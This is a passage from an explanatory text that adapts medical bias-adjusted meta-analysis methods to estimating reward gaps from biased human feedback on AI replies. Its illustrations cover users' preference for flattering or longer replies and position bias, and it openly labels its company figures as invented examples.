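Medical reviewers also have to decide what to do with large sources they don't trust. In 2001, the UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) commissioned a review of routine anti-D injections during pregnancy, which are meant to stop women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. The reviewers found 11 studies, most of them poorly designed, and NICE based its guidance mainly on the two that best matched British practice. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues reanalysed eight of the 11. For each study, they first listed every reason they could find why its result might differ from the answer to NICE's question.

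### Four steps for finding biases

The first step is to write down the target question, including the population, the treatments to compare and the outcome. NICE wanted to know whether Rhesus-negative women in the UK would develop antibodies that affect a later pregnancy if doctors offered them 500 units of anti-D at 28 weeks and again at 34. Without a target, the meaning of a pooled estimate is unclear. Villner and Bottai point out that when studies differ in design, treatment and outcome, a random-effects average describes the middle of the existing research, not the effect in any particular population.

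The second step is to write a short protocol for an idealized version of each study, with the population, treatments and outcome that the researchers planned but no internal flaws. It doesn't have to be feasible. For example, one Swedish study gave women a single dose of 1,250 units at 32 to 34 weeks and tested them eight months after the birth. Its idealized version would be the same but with a perfect comparison group.

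The third step is to find internal biases by comparing the real study with its idealized version. The Swedish researchers treated women between 1973 and 1977 but took their comparison group from records going back to 1968, so any change in care over those years could look like an effect of the injection. The fourth step is to find external biases by comparing the idealized version with the target question. The two differ in the country, the dose and its timing, and the date of the test.

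Comparing a study with its idealized version separates internal bias from external bias. If a study recruits different sorts of patients into its two groups, and neither sort matches the target population, the study has both kinds of bias. Turner and colleagues found it hard to say how much of the bias was internal and how much was external until they had an idealized study to compare with.

Their checklist has four main headings for internal bias. Selection bias means the groups differed from the start, and performance bias means they received different care apart from the treatment. Attrition bias means patients dropped out unevenly, and detection bias means researchers measured outcomes differently in the two groups. A fifth heading covers any other internal bias the assessors suspect. The headings for external bias are population, intervention, control and outcome. Reviewers can adapt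 the list. For example, *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children* uses separate internal headings for confounding and for how researchers measured exercise.

To apply the checklist to feedback, we can treat the two replies in a pair as the two groups in a trial. If the agreeable replies also tend to be longer, that is selection bias, as it would be if the treated patients were younger. Always showing the same kind of reply first is performance bias. Users who close the window on difficult pairs cause attrition bias, and users who click without reading cause detection bias. The external headings become the people who judged, the messages and replies they saw, and the question they answered.

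### Additive and proportional biases

Turner and colleagues also ask whether the size of each bias depends on the size of the true effect. An additive bias is independent of the true effect. For example, the Swedish study's older comparison group could make the injection look useful even if it did nothing. A proportional bias multiplies the true effect, as when a weaker dose shrinks the benefit, so it changes nothing if the true effect is zero. The assessors in *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, another bias-adjusted meta-analysis, classed a bias as additive if it could change the direction of the result rather than only its magnitude.

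For a gap in reward between two replies,

observed gap = m × true gap + b

where m is the proportional bias and b the additive bias. A wrong β is a proportional bias, because it only rescales the gap. If the frank reply really is better, some of the bias in the users' rankings must be additive, which is why fitting β couldn't rescue them.

Whether a bias is additive depends on the scale. Suppose users' liking for praise lowers the log-odds of choosing the frank reply by 1.05. That would reduce a 70% share to 45%, 50% to 26%, and 95% to 87%, so the bias is constant in log-odds but not in percentage points. Turner and colleagues recommend working on a scale where most biases are additive, which for choices between replies is probably the log-odds scale.

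To judge an additive bias, medical assessors imagine a study in which the treatment does nothing and ask what effect the bias would produce. The company can run such a study by writing pairs of equally good replies, adding praise to one reply in each pair, and counting how often users pick that reply.

### Judging bias without seeing the results

If the company's assessors know that the experts favoured the frank reply 72% of the time and the users 45%, they may be tempted to put the users' bias at 27 points. The corrected users' estimate would then also be 72%. This would count the experts' 25 judgements twice, while appearing to add independent support from the users' 10,000 judgements.

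Turner and colleagues warn against letting a study's results influence judgments of its biases, because their method assumes that an additive bias is independent of the study's estimate. They recommend assessing external biases without seeing the results, which is easy because the assessors only need the idealized protocol. Blinding is harder for internal biases. A third party could remove the results from the publications, but specialists may already know them. For *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, five quantitatively trained people judged the internal biases and a separate group of five subject specialists judged the external ones.

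The company's staff already know the 72% and 45% figures, so it could bring in four or five outsiders, which Turner and colleagues consider sufficient. It could show them the instructions, the screen and a sample of pairs, but none of the votes.

### The company's target question

The company's target question might describe a user who sends a flawed plan and receives two replies of the same length, one frank and one agreeable. After an hour with both replies and access to the facts, how much better would that user judge the frank one to be?

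The target specifies whose judgement counts, on what inputs and after how much reflection. Evidence can't determine these choices. A company that only wanted to predict clicks could ask about first impressions instead, and then the experts would be the more biased source. The table compares the target with the idealized version of each source, assuming that users were asked on screen which reply they preferred.

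| | Target question | Users' rankings, idealized | Experts' judgements, idealized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | The user who sent each message | The users who voted | The experts |
| Messages | A random sample describing flawed plans | The messages users voted on | The 25 messages the experts saw |
| Reflection | An hour, with the facts | A first impression after reading both replies | An hour, with the facts |
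| Question | Which reply is better for me? | Which reply do I prefer? | Which reply is better for this user? |

On this reading, users' liking for praise is an external bias. They prefer the agreeable reply at first sight, so even a perfect version of the source would record that preference. If the question on the screen had been which reply would help them more, the same liking would be an internal bias. Either classification works as long as the company doesn't count the bias twice.

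### Demonstrations

People giving demonstrations may lack the skill to produce what they want, which probably biases their demonstrations towards whatever is easy to produce. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that treats the crash site as the intended destination will infer the wrong location for the pad. Similarly, a financial expert who writes stiffly will supply stiff replies, and the reward model may learn to reward stiffness.

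Awkward controls sometimes add mainly noise, as the slipping controls did in Ghosal and colleagues' test, but controls that always slipped to the left would bias the feedback.

Another bias arises when the person never considers the best option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error in simulation, for instance with a person who considers only routes that end at the goal. To see what goes wrong, suppose that there are three possible replies:

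- The agreeable reply has a reward of 0.
- The frank reply has a reward of 1.
- A reply that first asks how much the user can afford to lose, and then gives frank advice, has a reward of 2.

An expert with β = 1 who never thinks of the third reply will write the frank one 73% of the time and the agreeable one 27%. An analyst who assumes the expert chose among all three will correctly fit a reward gap of 1 between the first two. But the expert never writes the third reply, so its fitted reward keeps falling as demonstrations accumulate, and with enough data this reply, the best of the three, gets the lowest score. If the reward model scores replies by their features, the scores of other replies that ask questions will fall too.

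The opposite error, leaving the third reply out of the choice set when the expert did consider it, does less damage. The analyst learns nothing about that reply but still estimates the other gap correctly, because in the Boltzmann formula the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. So a smaller choice set is the safer assumption when the analyst is unsure what the expert considered. The company could also fix the choice set at two by showing the expert the third reply beside their own and asking which is better.

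### Rankings

The clearest recent evidence on length bias comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising attorneys compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. The researchers then rewrote the weaker document in each pair to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. The share choosing the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

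To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it:

share before = 50% + Q + L and share after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the effect of length and Q the effect of the other differences. This gives an L of 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5) and a Q of 7.0 (0.7 to 13.2), so about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage was associated with its length. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more, and rewriting may have changed the documents' quality in other ways. But the company can't assume that expertise makes its experts immune to length.

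Other evidence points the opposite way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12). In ordinary training data, however, annotators chose the reply with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other reply had none.

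These results are compatible if length and structure usually accompany better content, because people may then favour long replies in ordinary data and still dislike padding. Adjusting for this confounding can introduce new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also made them less accurate and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

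The size of the length bias also varies with the data, so an estimate from one population is only a rough guide to another. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people preferred longer replies most often in Hindi, judging the longer one more relevant in 85.6% of comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests that annotators recruited without specific expertise might favour beginner-friendly answers, which would be an external bias if the target users were specialists.

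*PRIMEAPE* also measures position bias, but in AI judges. The judges chose whichever reply came first, even when the order was swapped, in 11.5% to 18.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second in only 1.9% to 8.6%. These rates may not hold for people. The company can randomize the order, which turns an additive bias into a mild pull towards 50%. For example, if 15% of users always click the first reply and the rest favour the frank one 70% of the time, the frank reply's overall share will be 67%.

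*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares AI models, lists other possible biases but does not measure them. Voters may favour replies that sound confident, contain emojis or arrive quickly. They may also give too much weight to the opening lines, or not read both replies.

### Corrections

A person correcting a system starts from what the system proposed and may stay too close to it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Of the errors the researchers had planted, participants caught 82% of those such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what to count.

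If the company's users behave similarly, they will fix a wrong date in a reply and leave its bad advice alone. Under the broad interpretation of corrections, in which the user chose among all possible rewrites, leaving the advice unchanged counts as evidence that it was good. This is another choice-set error, because the user considered only small changes to the reply. The bias favours whatever the assistant already does, especially where its faults are hard to see.

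Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort by asking half the participants to correct each figure they rejected. These participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, and were about as accurate as the others (68% against 66%). People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, which is a concern for a company whose annotators are its own users. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

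The experiment doesn't isolate anchoring because every participant saw a suggested figure. We can't tell how many of the difficult errors people would have made when reading the tables unaided. Simulations are even less informative here. Metz and colleagues kept only simulated corrections that improved on the original behaviour, which rules out harmful ones.

### Critiques and flattery

The other half of Beck and colleagues' participants gave critiques, marking each figure only as correct or incorrect. The detection rates of 82% and 31% combine both halves, so they are also the closest evidence that critics respond more to obvious faults than to important ones. Critiques are ambiguous too, since a thumbs-down on a frank reply could mean that the advice was wrong, the tone was cold or the reply took too long. An analyst who treats it as a verdict on the advice will learn to avoid frankness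 even if users only objected to the delay.

The best experiments on flattery also use critiques, since participants rate one assistant rather than compare two replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned them to replies that sided with the narrator or participant, or to replies that didn't. In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality. Those who received supportive replies also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, so the higher ratings went to replies that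 arguably served people worse.

More flattery doesn't always raise ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each person one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two flattered to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with their version, and in another, 198 got help with emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the flattering versions did no better than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Likewise, in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings generally rose with validation up to a mild level and fell when the flattery became obvious.

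So the company should expect users to penalize frankness more than they reward additional praise, and the bias will depend on how agreeable the alternative to the frank reply is. Some of the penalty may not be bias. In Naveed and Fain's email study, the accurate version didn't lead to detectably better final emails, and users might still prefer a more respectful assistant after an hour's thought.

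It is less clear how far these results apply to rankings. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people a flattering reply beside a plain one, the participants chose the flattering one only about half the time. This may be because the flattery was aimed at someone else, whereas the company's users read praise for their own plans.

### How much a missed bias can matter

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much a small omission can distort the reward. Hong and colleagues measure the error in an assumed human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true behaviour. This divergence is zero when the model gives every action the right probability.

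Their first theorem holds for any environment with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation, yet for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. If their reward parameter is almost zero, they are enormously attracted to a tiny interval around the number they picked, and otherwise they behave as the model assumes. The interval can be so narrow that the attraction hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes their pick overwhelming evidence that the parameter is almost zero. An analyst who doesn't know about the attraction will infer something else. Real people are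 unlikely to have biases so precisely matched to the data.

The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if an action becomes less popular as a parameter rises, it can't become popular again as the parameter rises further. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

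where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that the data pick out a single reward function, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the concavity condition fails.

An error within the theorem's limit can still reverse which reply the company prefers. Suppose the true gap between the company's replies is 0.85, which gives a 70% share at β = 1, and the users' liking for praise reduces the share to 45%. The company then infers a gap of −0.20, an error of 1.05, and prefers the wrong reply. The divergence between the two shares is only 0.13, and c is at least 0.17 over this range of gaps, so the theorem allows an error of up to 1.25.

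Hong and colleagues support the optimistic theorem with experiments. They trained a program to imitate the ten Lunar Lander players and treated it as the real human. They then changed the assumed model of the human step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and a reward model for written replies has to infer far more.

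Later theory is less reassuring about errors in the assumed discount factor, as the worst-case result described earlier shows. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most linearly with such an error, but their bound includes the factor 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed discount factors. This factor is about 10,000 when both are near 0.99, so the bound guarantees little for people who plan far ahead.

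### A completed checklist

The table below applies the checklist to the company's two sources, with invented details where the example so far has none. It lists haste and the liking for praise as one bias, because they probably go together and Turner and colleagues' method assumes that the listed biases are independent. For the same reason, Turner and colleagues regretted listing dose and timing separately.

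Several of the experts' biases favour the frank reply, whereas the users' main bias favours the agreeable one, so the true gap could lie between the two estimates. Next, the company has to estimate the size of each listed bias and how uncertain that estimate is.

| Heading and question | Users' 10,000 rankings | Experts' 25 judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Internal: selection.** Are the replies alike apart from frankness? | No. Agreeable replies are longer. Probably favours agreeable; additive | No. Same replies, so probably the same direction; additive |
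| **Internal: performance.** Was the order random? | Unclear. The company kept no record. Direction unknown; additive | Yes. At most a slight pull towards 50%; roughly proportional |
| **Internal: attrition.** Did people judge every pair they saw? | No. Users could skip pairs. Direction unknown; additive | Yes. No bias suspected |
| **Internal: detection.** Did people read both replies and judge them without outside pressure? | Often not. Random clicks pull the share towards 50%; roughly proportional | Partly. They read both, but could guess which reply the company hoped would win. Favours frank; additive |
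| **External: population.** Are the judges the people in the target question? | Partly. Only users who chose to vote. Direction unknown; additive | No. Experts may value accuracy more than users do. Favours frank; additive |
| **External: messages.** Are they typical of flawed plans that users describe? | Mostly. Little bias suspected | Unclear. Staff picked the 25, perhaps for their obvious flaws. Exaggerates the gap; proportional |
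| **External: outcome.** Does the answer reflect the user's own considered judgement? | No. A first impression, coloured by praise. Favours agreeable; additive, and probably the largest bias | Partly. An hour's thought, but without knowing the user's circumstances. Direction unknown; additive |

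## Pooling with an explicit allowance for bias

The checklist records which way each bias probably leans, but a meta-analysis needs numbers. Turner and colleagues ask assessors for a best guess at the size of each bias and a measure of how unsure they are about that guess. The guess shifts the study's estimate, and the uncertainty widens its standard error. After that, the calculation is an ordinary meta-analysis.

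### The bias-adjusted model

Let θ be the answer to the target question, such as the true gap in reward between two replies. Source i gives an estimate yᵢ, whose noise has variance sᵢ². Nobody knows the source's bias exactly, so the assessors describe it by a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Then

yᵢ = θ + biasᵢ + noiseᵢ

On average yᵢ equals θ + μᵢ, so subtracting μᵢ removes the expected bias. The uncertainty about the bias remains, and if bias and noise are independent, their variances add. The sources may also differ in ways that none of the listed biases explains. This leftover heterogeneity gets a variance of τ², the same for every source. So

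adjusted estimate = yᵢ − μᵢ and variance = sᵢ² + σᵢ² + τ²

and with weights wᵢ equal to one over this variance,

pooled estimate = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ) / Σ wᵢ and standard error = 1/√(Σ wᵢ)

If a source has several independent biases, μᵢ is the sum of their means and σᵢ² is the sum of their variances. The derivation uses only means and variances, so the biases don't have to follow a normal distribution.

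Collecting more data reduces a source's sampling variance sᵢ² but not its bias variance σᵢ², so the source's weight can never exceed 1/σᵢ². Plain inverse-variance weighting has no such limit. A random-effects model has one, but it is the same for every source, and the model never shifts an estimate to correct for bias.

Proportional biases need one more step. If a source's estimate is m × θ + b plus noise, the analyst subtracts the mean of b and divides by the mean of m:

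adjusted estimate = (yᵢ − mean of b) / mean of m

variance = (sᵢ² + variance of b + θ² × variance of m) / (mean of m)²

An uncertain multiplier adds more uncertainty when the true gap is large, so the variance includes θ. Since θ is unknown, Turner and colleagues use the adjusted estimate instead.

### A worked example

The comparison of frank and agreeable replies is subject to many biases, so it is easier to begin with another of the company's questions, whether a reply about investments should include a worked example. The numbers are again invented. Experts judged about 100 pairs, which staff had edited so that both replies were equally long. Their judgments give a reward gap of 0.10 in favour of including the example, with a variance of 0.04. Users judged about 42,500 pairs in which the reply with the example was longer, and their judgments give a gap of 0.50 with a variance of 0.0001.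 Both estimates assume β = 1, so the gaps are in log-odds.

Plain pooling gives the experts a weight of 25 and the users a weight of 10,000, so the pooled gap is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01.

Now suppose the assessors think that users favour longer replies at first sight. They put this bias at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and consider the experts' bias negligible. With no leftover heterogeneity, the calculation becomes:

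- Experts: the gap stays at 0.10 with a variance of 0.04, so the weight is 25.
- Users: the gap becomes 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The variance becomes 0.0001 + 0.3² = 0.0901, so the weight is 11.1.
- Pooled: (25 × 0.10 + 11.1 × 0.30) / 36.1 = 0.16, with a standard error of 1/√36.1, or 0.17.

The 95% interval now runs from −0.16 to 0.49, so the company can't tell whether the example helps. Under plain pooling the interval ran from 0.48 to 0.52.

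Almost all of the variance in the users' estimate comes from uncertainty about their bias. Their 42,500 judgements therefore provide less information than 50 unbiased ones, and collecting ten times as many would make no noticeable difference to the company. The users' judgements still lower the pooled standard error, which would be 0.20 with the experts alone.

The result depends on what the company assumes about the bias:

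| Users' assumed bias (mean ± standard deviation) | Users' share of the weight | Pooled gap | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, certain | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, certain | 99.8% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 ± 0.1 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 ± 0.3 | 31% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0 ± 0.3 | 31% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 ± 0.3 | 31% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 ± 1 | 4% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Completely unknown | 0% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

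An error in the assumed mean bias shifts the pooled gap by that error multiplied by the users' share of the weight. If the company is certain that the bias is 0.2 and it is really 0.4, the pooled gap will be too high by 0.2, and the standard error of 0.01 will not reflect this error. If the company instead gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.3, the same mistake moves the pooled gap by only 0.06, so being too sure about the bias does more damage than guessing its size badly.

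### Why quality scores fail

A simpler idea is to score each study for quality and multiply its weight by the score. Villner and Bottai describe an influential scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomized trials a weight of 1, registry-based studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Schemes like this reduce the influence of weak studies but don't correct their bias.

If the company gave its users a score of 0.1, their weight would fall from 10,000 to 1,000 and the pooled gap would still be 0.49. To reach 0.16 by weighting alone, it would need a score of about 0.0005, which nobody filling in a quality form would choose. Scores also fail when every source is biased in the same direction. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, so if both experts and users overrate worked examples, the pooled estimate will be too high whatever the weights.

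Turner and colleagues add that many items on quality forms may be unrelated to bias. Sterne, in *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, cites a count of 25 such forms, which had 3 to 34 items each and often did not define quality. He also quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who called quality scoring "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". Cochrane now advises its reviewers against using the scores.

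### The anti-D studies

Turner and colleagues tried their model on the eight studies of anti-D injections. One person completed the checklists, and four assessors read the original papers and discussed them. Each assessor then judged the biases independently. For an additive bias, the assessor considered the effect it would produce if the injection did nothing, and marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as not.

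A range like this covers 67% of the probability, which for a normal distribution is about one standard deviation on either side of the mean. Its midpoint therefore gives μ and half its width gives σ. Turner and colleagues chose 67% because people judge ranges of moderate certainty better than very wide ones. To help them choose numbers, the assessors first rated each bias as none, low, medium or high. On this scale, a bias that could plausibly change the risk by a factor of 0.7 in either direction is on the border between medium and high. In a trial with 10 cases in each group, allowing for this bias is like losing about four cases from each.

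The Swedish study's odds ratio was 0.24 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.10), where a value below 1 means the injection prevents antibodies. The assessors expected several of the study's biases to exaggerate the injection's benefit, and adjusting for additive biases raised the odds ratio to 0.39 (0.05 to 3.04).

*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with ten studies. Four people with quantitative training (one of them an obstetrician) judged the internal biases, and four anti-D specialists judged the external ones. The two analyses made their adjustments in different orders, so their middle columns aren't directly comparable.

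| Analysis | Unadjusted odds ratio | Partly adjusted | Adjusted for all biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, eight studies | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.57), additive biases only | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) |
| 2012, ten studies | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.36) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.53), internal biases only | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56) |

Adjustment did not change the conclusion that the injections work in either analysis, but it made the evidence look much weaker. In the 2009 analysis, it almost tripled the variance of the pooled result. The unadjusted result was about as precise as a large study with 20 cases among treated women and 71 among untreated women, while the adjusted result was equivalent to one with 7 and 28.

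The largest study, a British trial of more than 6,000 women, lost the most precision. Its standard error almost doubled after adjustment for additive biases and rose by a further 74% after adjustment for proportional ones. But a study can lose precision and still gain weight relative to the others. In the 2012 analysis, this study received 31% of the weight, more than any other, because the assessors rated the other studies worse.

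In 2009 the full adjustment moved the pooled odds ratio away from 1, whereas the 2012 adjustment moved it towards 1. This was because the assessors' opinions differed, not because the 2012 analysis had two extra studies. When the 2012 team left those studies out, the adjusted odds ratio for the original eight was still 0.31 (0.16 to 0.61), compared with 0.25 in 2009. The 2009 assessors were the paper's four authors, none of them a specialist in anti-D, and they were least confident in their judgements about dose. The difference between the two adjusted odds ratios is small compared with the width of either interval, which is some reassurance that the ranges were wide enough.

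In the 2009 panel, the four assessors' judgements, used separately, gave odds ratios of 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31. Turner and colleagues pooled them by taking the median of the adjusted estimates and the median of their standard errors, so that the result would represent a typical assessor and no single assessor could dominate it. They prefer to report serious disagreements separately instead of averaging them.

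The estimated leftover heterogeneity fell to zero in both years. Turner and colleagues treat this as a sign that the assessors had found the main biases, but it is weak evidence because wider standard errors make any set of results look more consistent. In 2009, the variance of the studies' estimates fell by 61% after full adjustment, but their typical variance from noise and bias also nearly tripled.

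### Frank and agreeable replies

To return to the company's main question, suppose four outsiders have worked through the checklist without seeing any votes, and their pooled judgements give the invented figures below. A positive gap favours the frank reply.

| | Users' 10,000 rankings | Experts' 25 judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted gap (variance) | −0.20 (0.0004) | 0.94 (0.198) |
| Additive bias, b | −0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
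| Proportional bias, m | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.25 ± 0.25 |
| Adjusted gap (variance) | 0.75 (0.40) | 0.60 (0.20) |

The directions of these biases follow the completed checklist. The users' adjusted gap, for example, is (−0.20 + 0.8)/0.8 = 0.75.

Plain pooling gives −0.20 with a standard error of 0.02, which would leave the company nearly certain that the agreeable reply is better. The adjusted version gives 0.65 with a standard error of 0.36, which means the frank reply would be better in about 66% of pairs, with a 95% interval from 48% to 80%. The company now has a moderate preference for the frank reply, which is the right one under the assumption made at the outset that the true share is 70%.

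Much of this comes from opinion. The rankings contribute −0.25 to the users' adjusted gap of 0.75, and the assessors' view of the additive bias contributes 1.0. The company should therefore find out how far that view would have to change to reverse the verdict. If the other figures stay the same, the pooled gap turns negative only when the assessors put the users' additive bias at about +0.8, which would mean that hurried users are strongly drawn to criticism. Anyone who has read the evidence on flattery is unlikely to believe that. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, recommend a published method for calculating such thresholds, so that assessors can concentrate on the studies whose biases could alter the conclusion.

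### The ceiling on a biased class of sources

So far the company has treated all its user rankings as one source. It would be a mistake to split them into monthly batches and treat each month as a separate study with its own bias of 0.2 ± 0.3, because users who like long replies in March also like them in April. With enough months, the separate biases would average out in the calculation and the standard error would shrink towards zero, even though the shared bias would remain.

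Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, worked out how much a whole class of flawed studies can contribute when its members share some of their bias. Their model has three layers. Within one meta-analysis, each flawed study has its own bias, and these biases vary around a local average with variance κ². The local average varies from one meta-analysis to the next with variance φ². Finally, the average across all meta-analyses is known only with variance σ₀², because someone had to estimate it from past data. Sterne, who helped develop the model, gives the smallest variance that n flawed studies can achieve, even if each is so large that it has no noise:

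minimum variance = κ²/n + φ² + σ₀²

Adding studies reduces only the first term. As n grows, the variance approaches φ² + σ₀², so the class can never supply more information than 1/(φ² + σ₀²). Subtracting a known average bias shifts the estimate but doesn't make it more precise.

Sterne fitted the model to 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses. The flaw was poor concealment of treatment allocation, so staff enrolling patients might have been able to foresee each patient's treatment. On average, the flawed trials had odds ratios 37% lower than the sound ones, which made treatments look better. The fitted variances, on the log-odds scale, were κ² = 0.25, φ² = 0.06 and σ₀² = 0.009.

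| Flawed trials, each of unlimited size | Minimum variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.069 | 0.26 |

If the treatment has no effect, a sound trial of a rare outcome has a variance of about 2 divided by the number of cases in each group. A variance of 0.069 therefore corresponds to about 29 cases in each group, so one sound trial of that modest size would be as informative as any number of very large flawed ones.

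The ceiling is uncertain because the 95% interval for φ² runs from 0.00 to 0.26, so the equivalent sound trial could have anywhere from 7 to more than 200 cases in each group. Larger collections of past trials would reduce σ₀² but not φ², which, as Sterne points out, is a property of the bias itself.

Sterne also applied the fitted values to a review of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia. The review had 16 trials with poor or unclear concealment and 5 with good concealment. The 16 trials' share of the weight fell from 81% to 37%. In a review of treatments for endometriosis, the share of such trials fell from 75% to 45%.

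The same formula covers the company's monthly batches. Suppose the users' bias has a variance of 0.09, of which 0.06 is common to every month and 0.03 is specific to each month. The average of ten very large batches then has a variance of at least 0.03/10 + 0.06 = 0.063. When the company adds the experts, the pooled standard error is 0.16, only slightly lower than the 0.17 it gets with a single batch. If it had wrongly treated the ten biases as independent, it would have reported a standard error of 0.09. Under these assumptions, user rankings can never provide more information than about 70 unbiased judgements, however many rankings the company collects.

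Turner and colleagues accept that their model probably gives biased studies too much weight, because it doesn't allow for bias shared between studies. But they also point out a way to raise the limit on how much flawed trials can contribute. Welton's model uses only the fact that a trial belongs to the flawed class, whereas assessors who read the trial's report may be able to narrow down its particular bias. For the company, that would mean learning why users favour long replies, perhaps by recording whether they scroll to the end before voting.

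### Bias estimates from past studies

An analyst can estimate the mean and variance of a bias from past meta-analyses instead of asking for opinions. Each meta-analysis needs to include both sound and flawed trials of the same treatment, so that comparing the two groups shows how far the flaw moves the results. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012) assembled 1,973 trials from 234 meta-analyses in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*. They found that trials without clear double blinding, where patients or staff may have known who was getting which treatment, exaggerated benefits by 13% on average. For subjective outcomes, the average exaggeration was 22%, and the lack of blinding also added a standard deviation of 0.37 to the differences between trials. Most feedback on replies is subjective too, so reward learning probably resembles medicine's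 worst case, unblinded trials with subjective outcomes.

The estimated bias can vary between collections. Sterne lists six estimates of the effect of poor concealment, each the odds ratio in flawed trials divided by that in sound ones. They range from 0.60 to 1.02, with a combined estimate of 0.79. The trials used for the fitted values above gave 0.66, so an analyst who relied on them alone may have corrected other meta-analyses too much.

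An average from past studies can also be a poor guide to a particular case. *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis* (Jones, Ades and colleagues, 2018) examined 17 trials of immunoglobulin for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.45, and correcting for poor blinding with Savović and colleagues' figures raised it only to 0.50. Yet the most recent trial, which reviewers judged to be at low risk of every bias they considered, had an odds ratio of 0.99 even after the model moved it towards the average. The treatment may really have worked better in the other trials, or their biases may have been larger than the historical average.

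### How well opinion and data agree

If experts can reliably recognize biased studies, their rankings should match those estimated from the data. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, using pairs of trials from the same meta-analysis. They chose the trials that a statistical model estimated to have the highest and lowest biases, and asked experienced assessors which was more biased. The assessors saw summaries of the trials' methods but not their results.

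The assessors judged the two trials equally biased in 68% of cases. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time for concealment and for blinding, but only 59% for the method of randomization and 56% for missing data. Guessing would give 50%. Both 79% figures are based on few choices (14 and 24). The assessors might have done better with the full papers, and the model could have been wrong, since nobody knows the true bias of any of these trials. Even so, the results suggest that experts can't rank biases finely from a written description.

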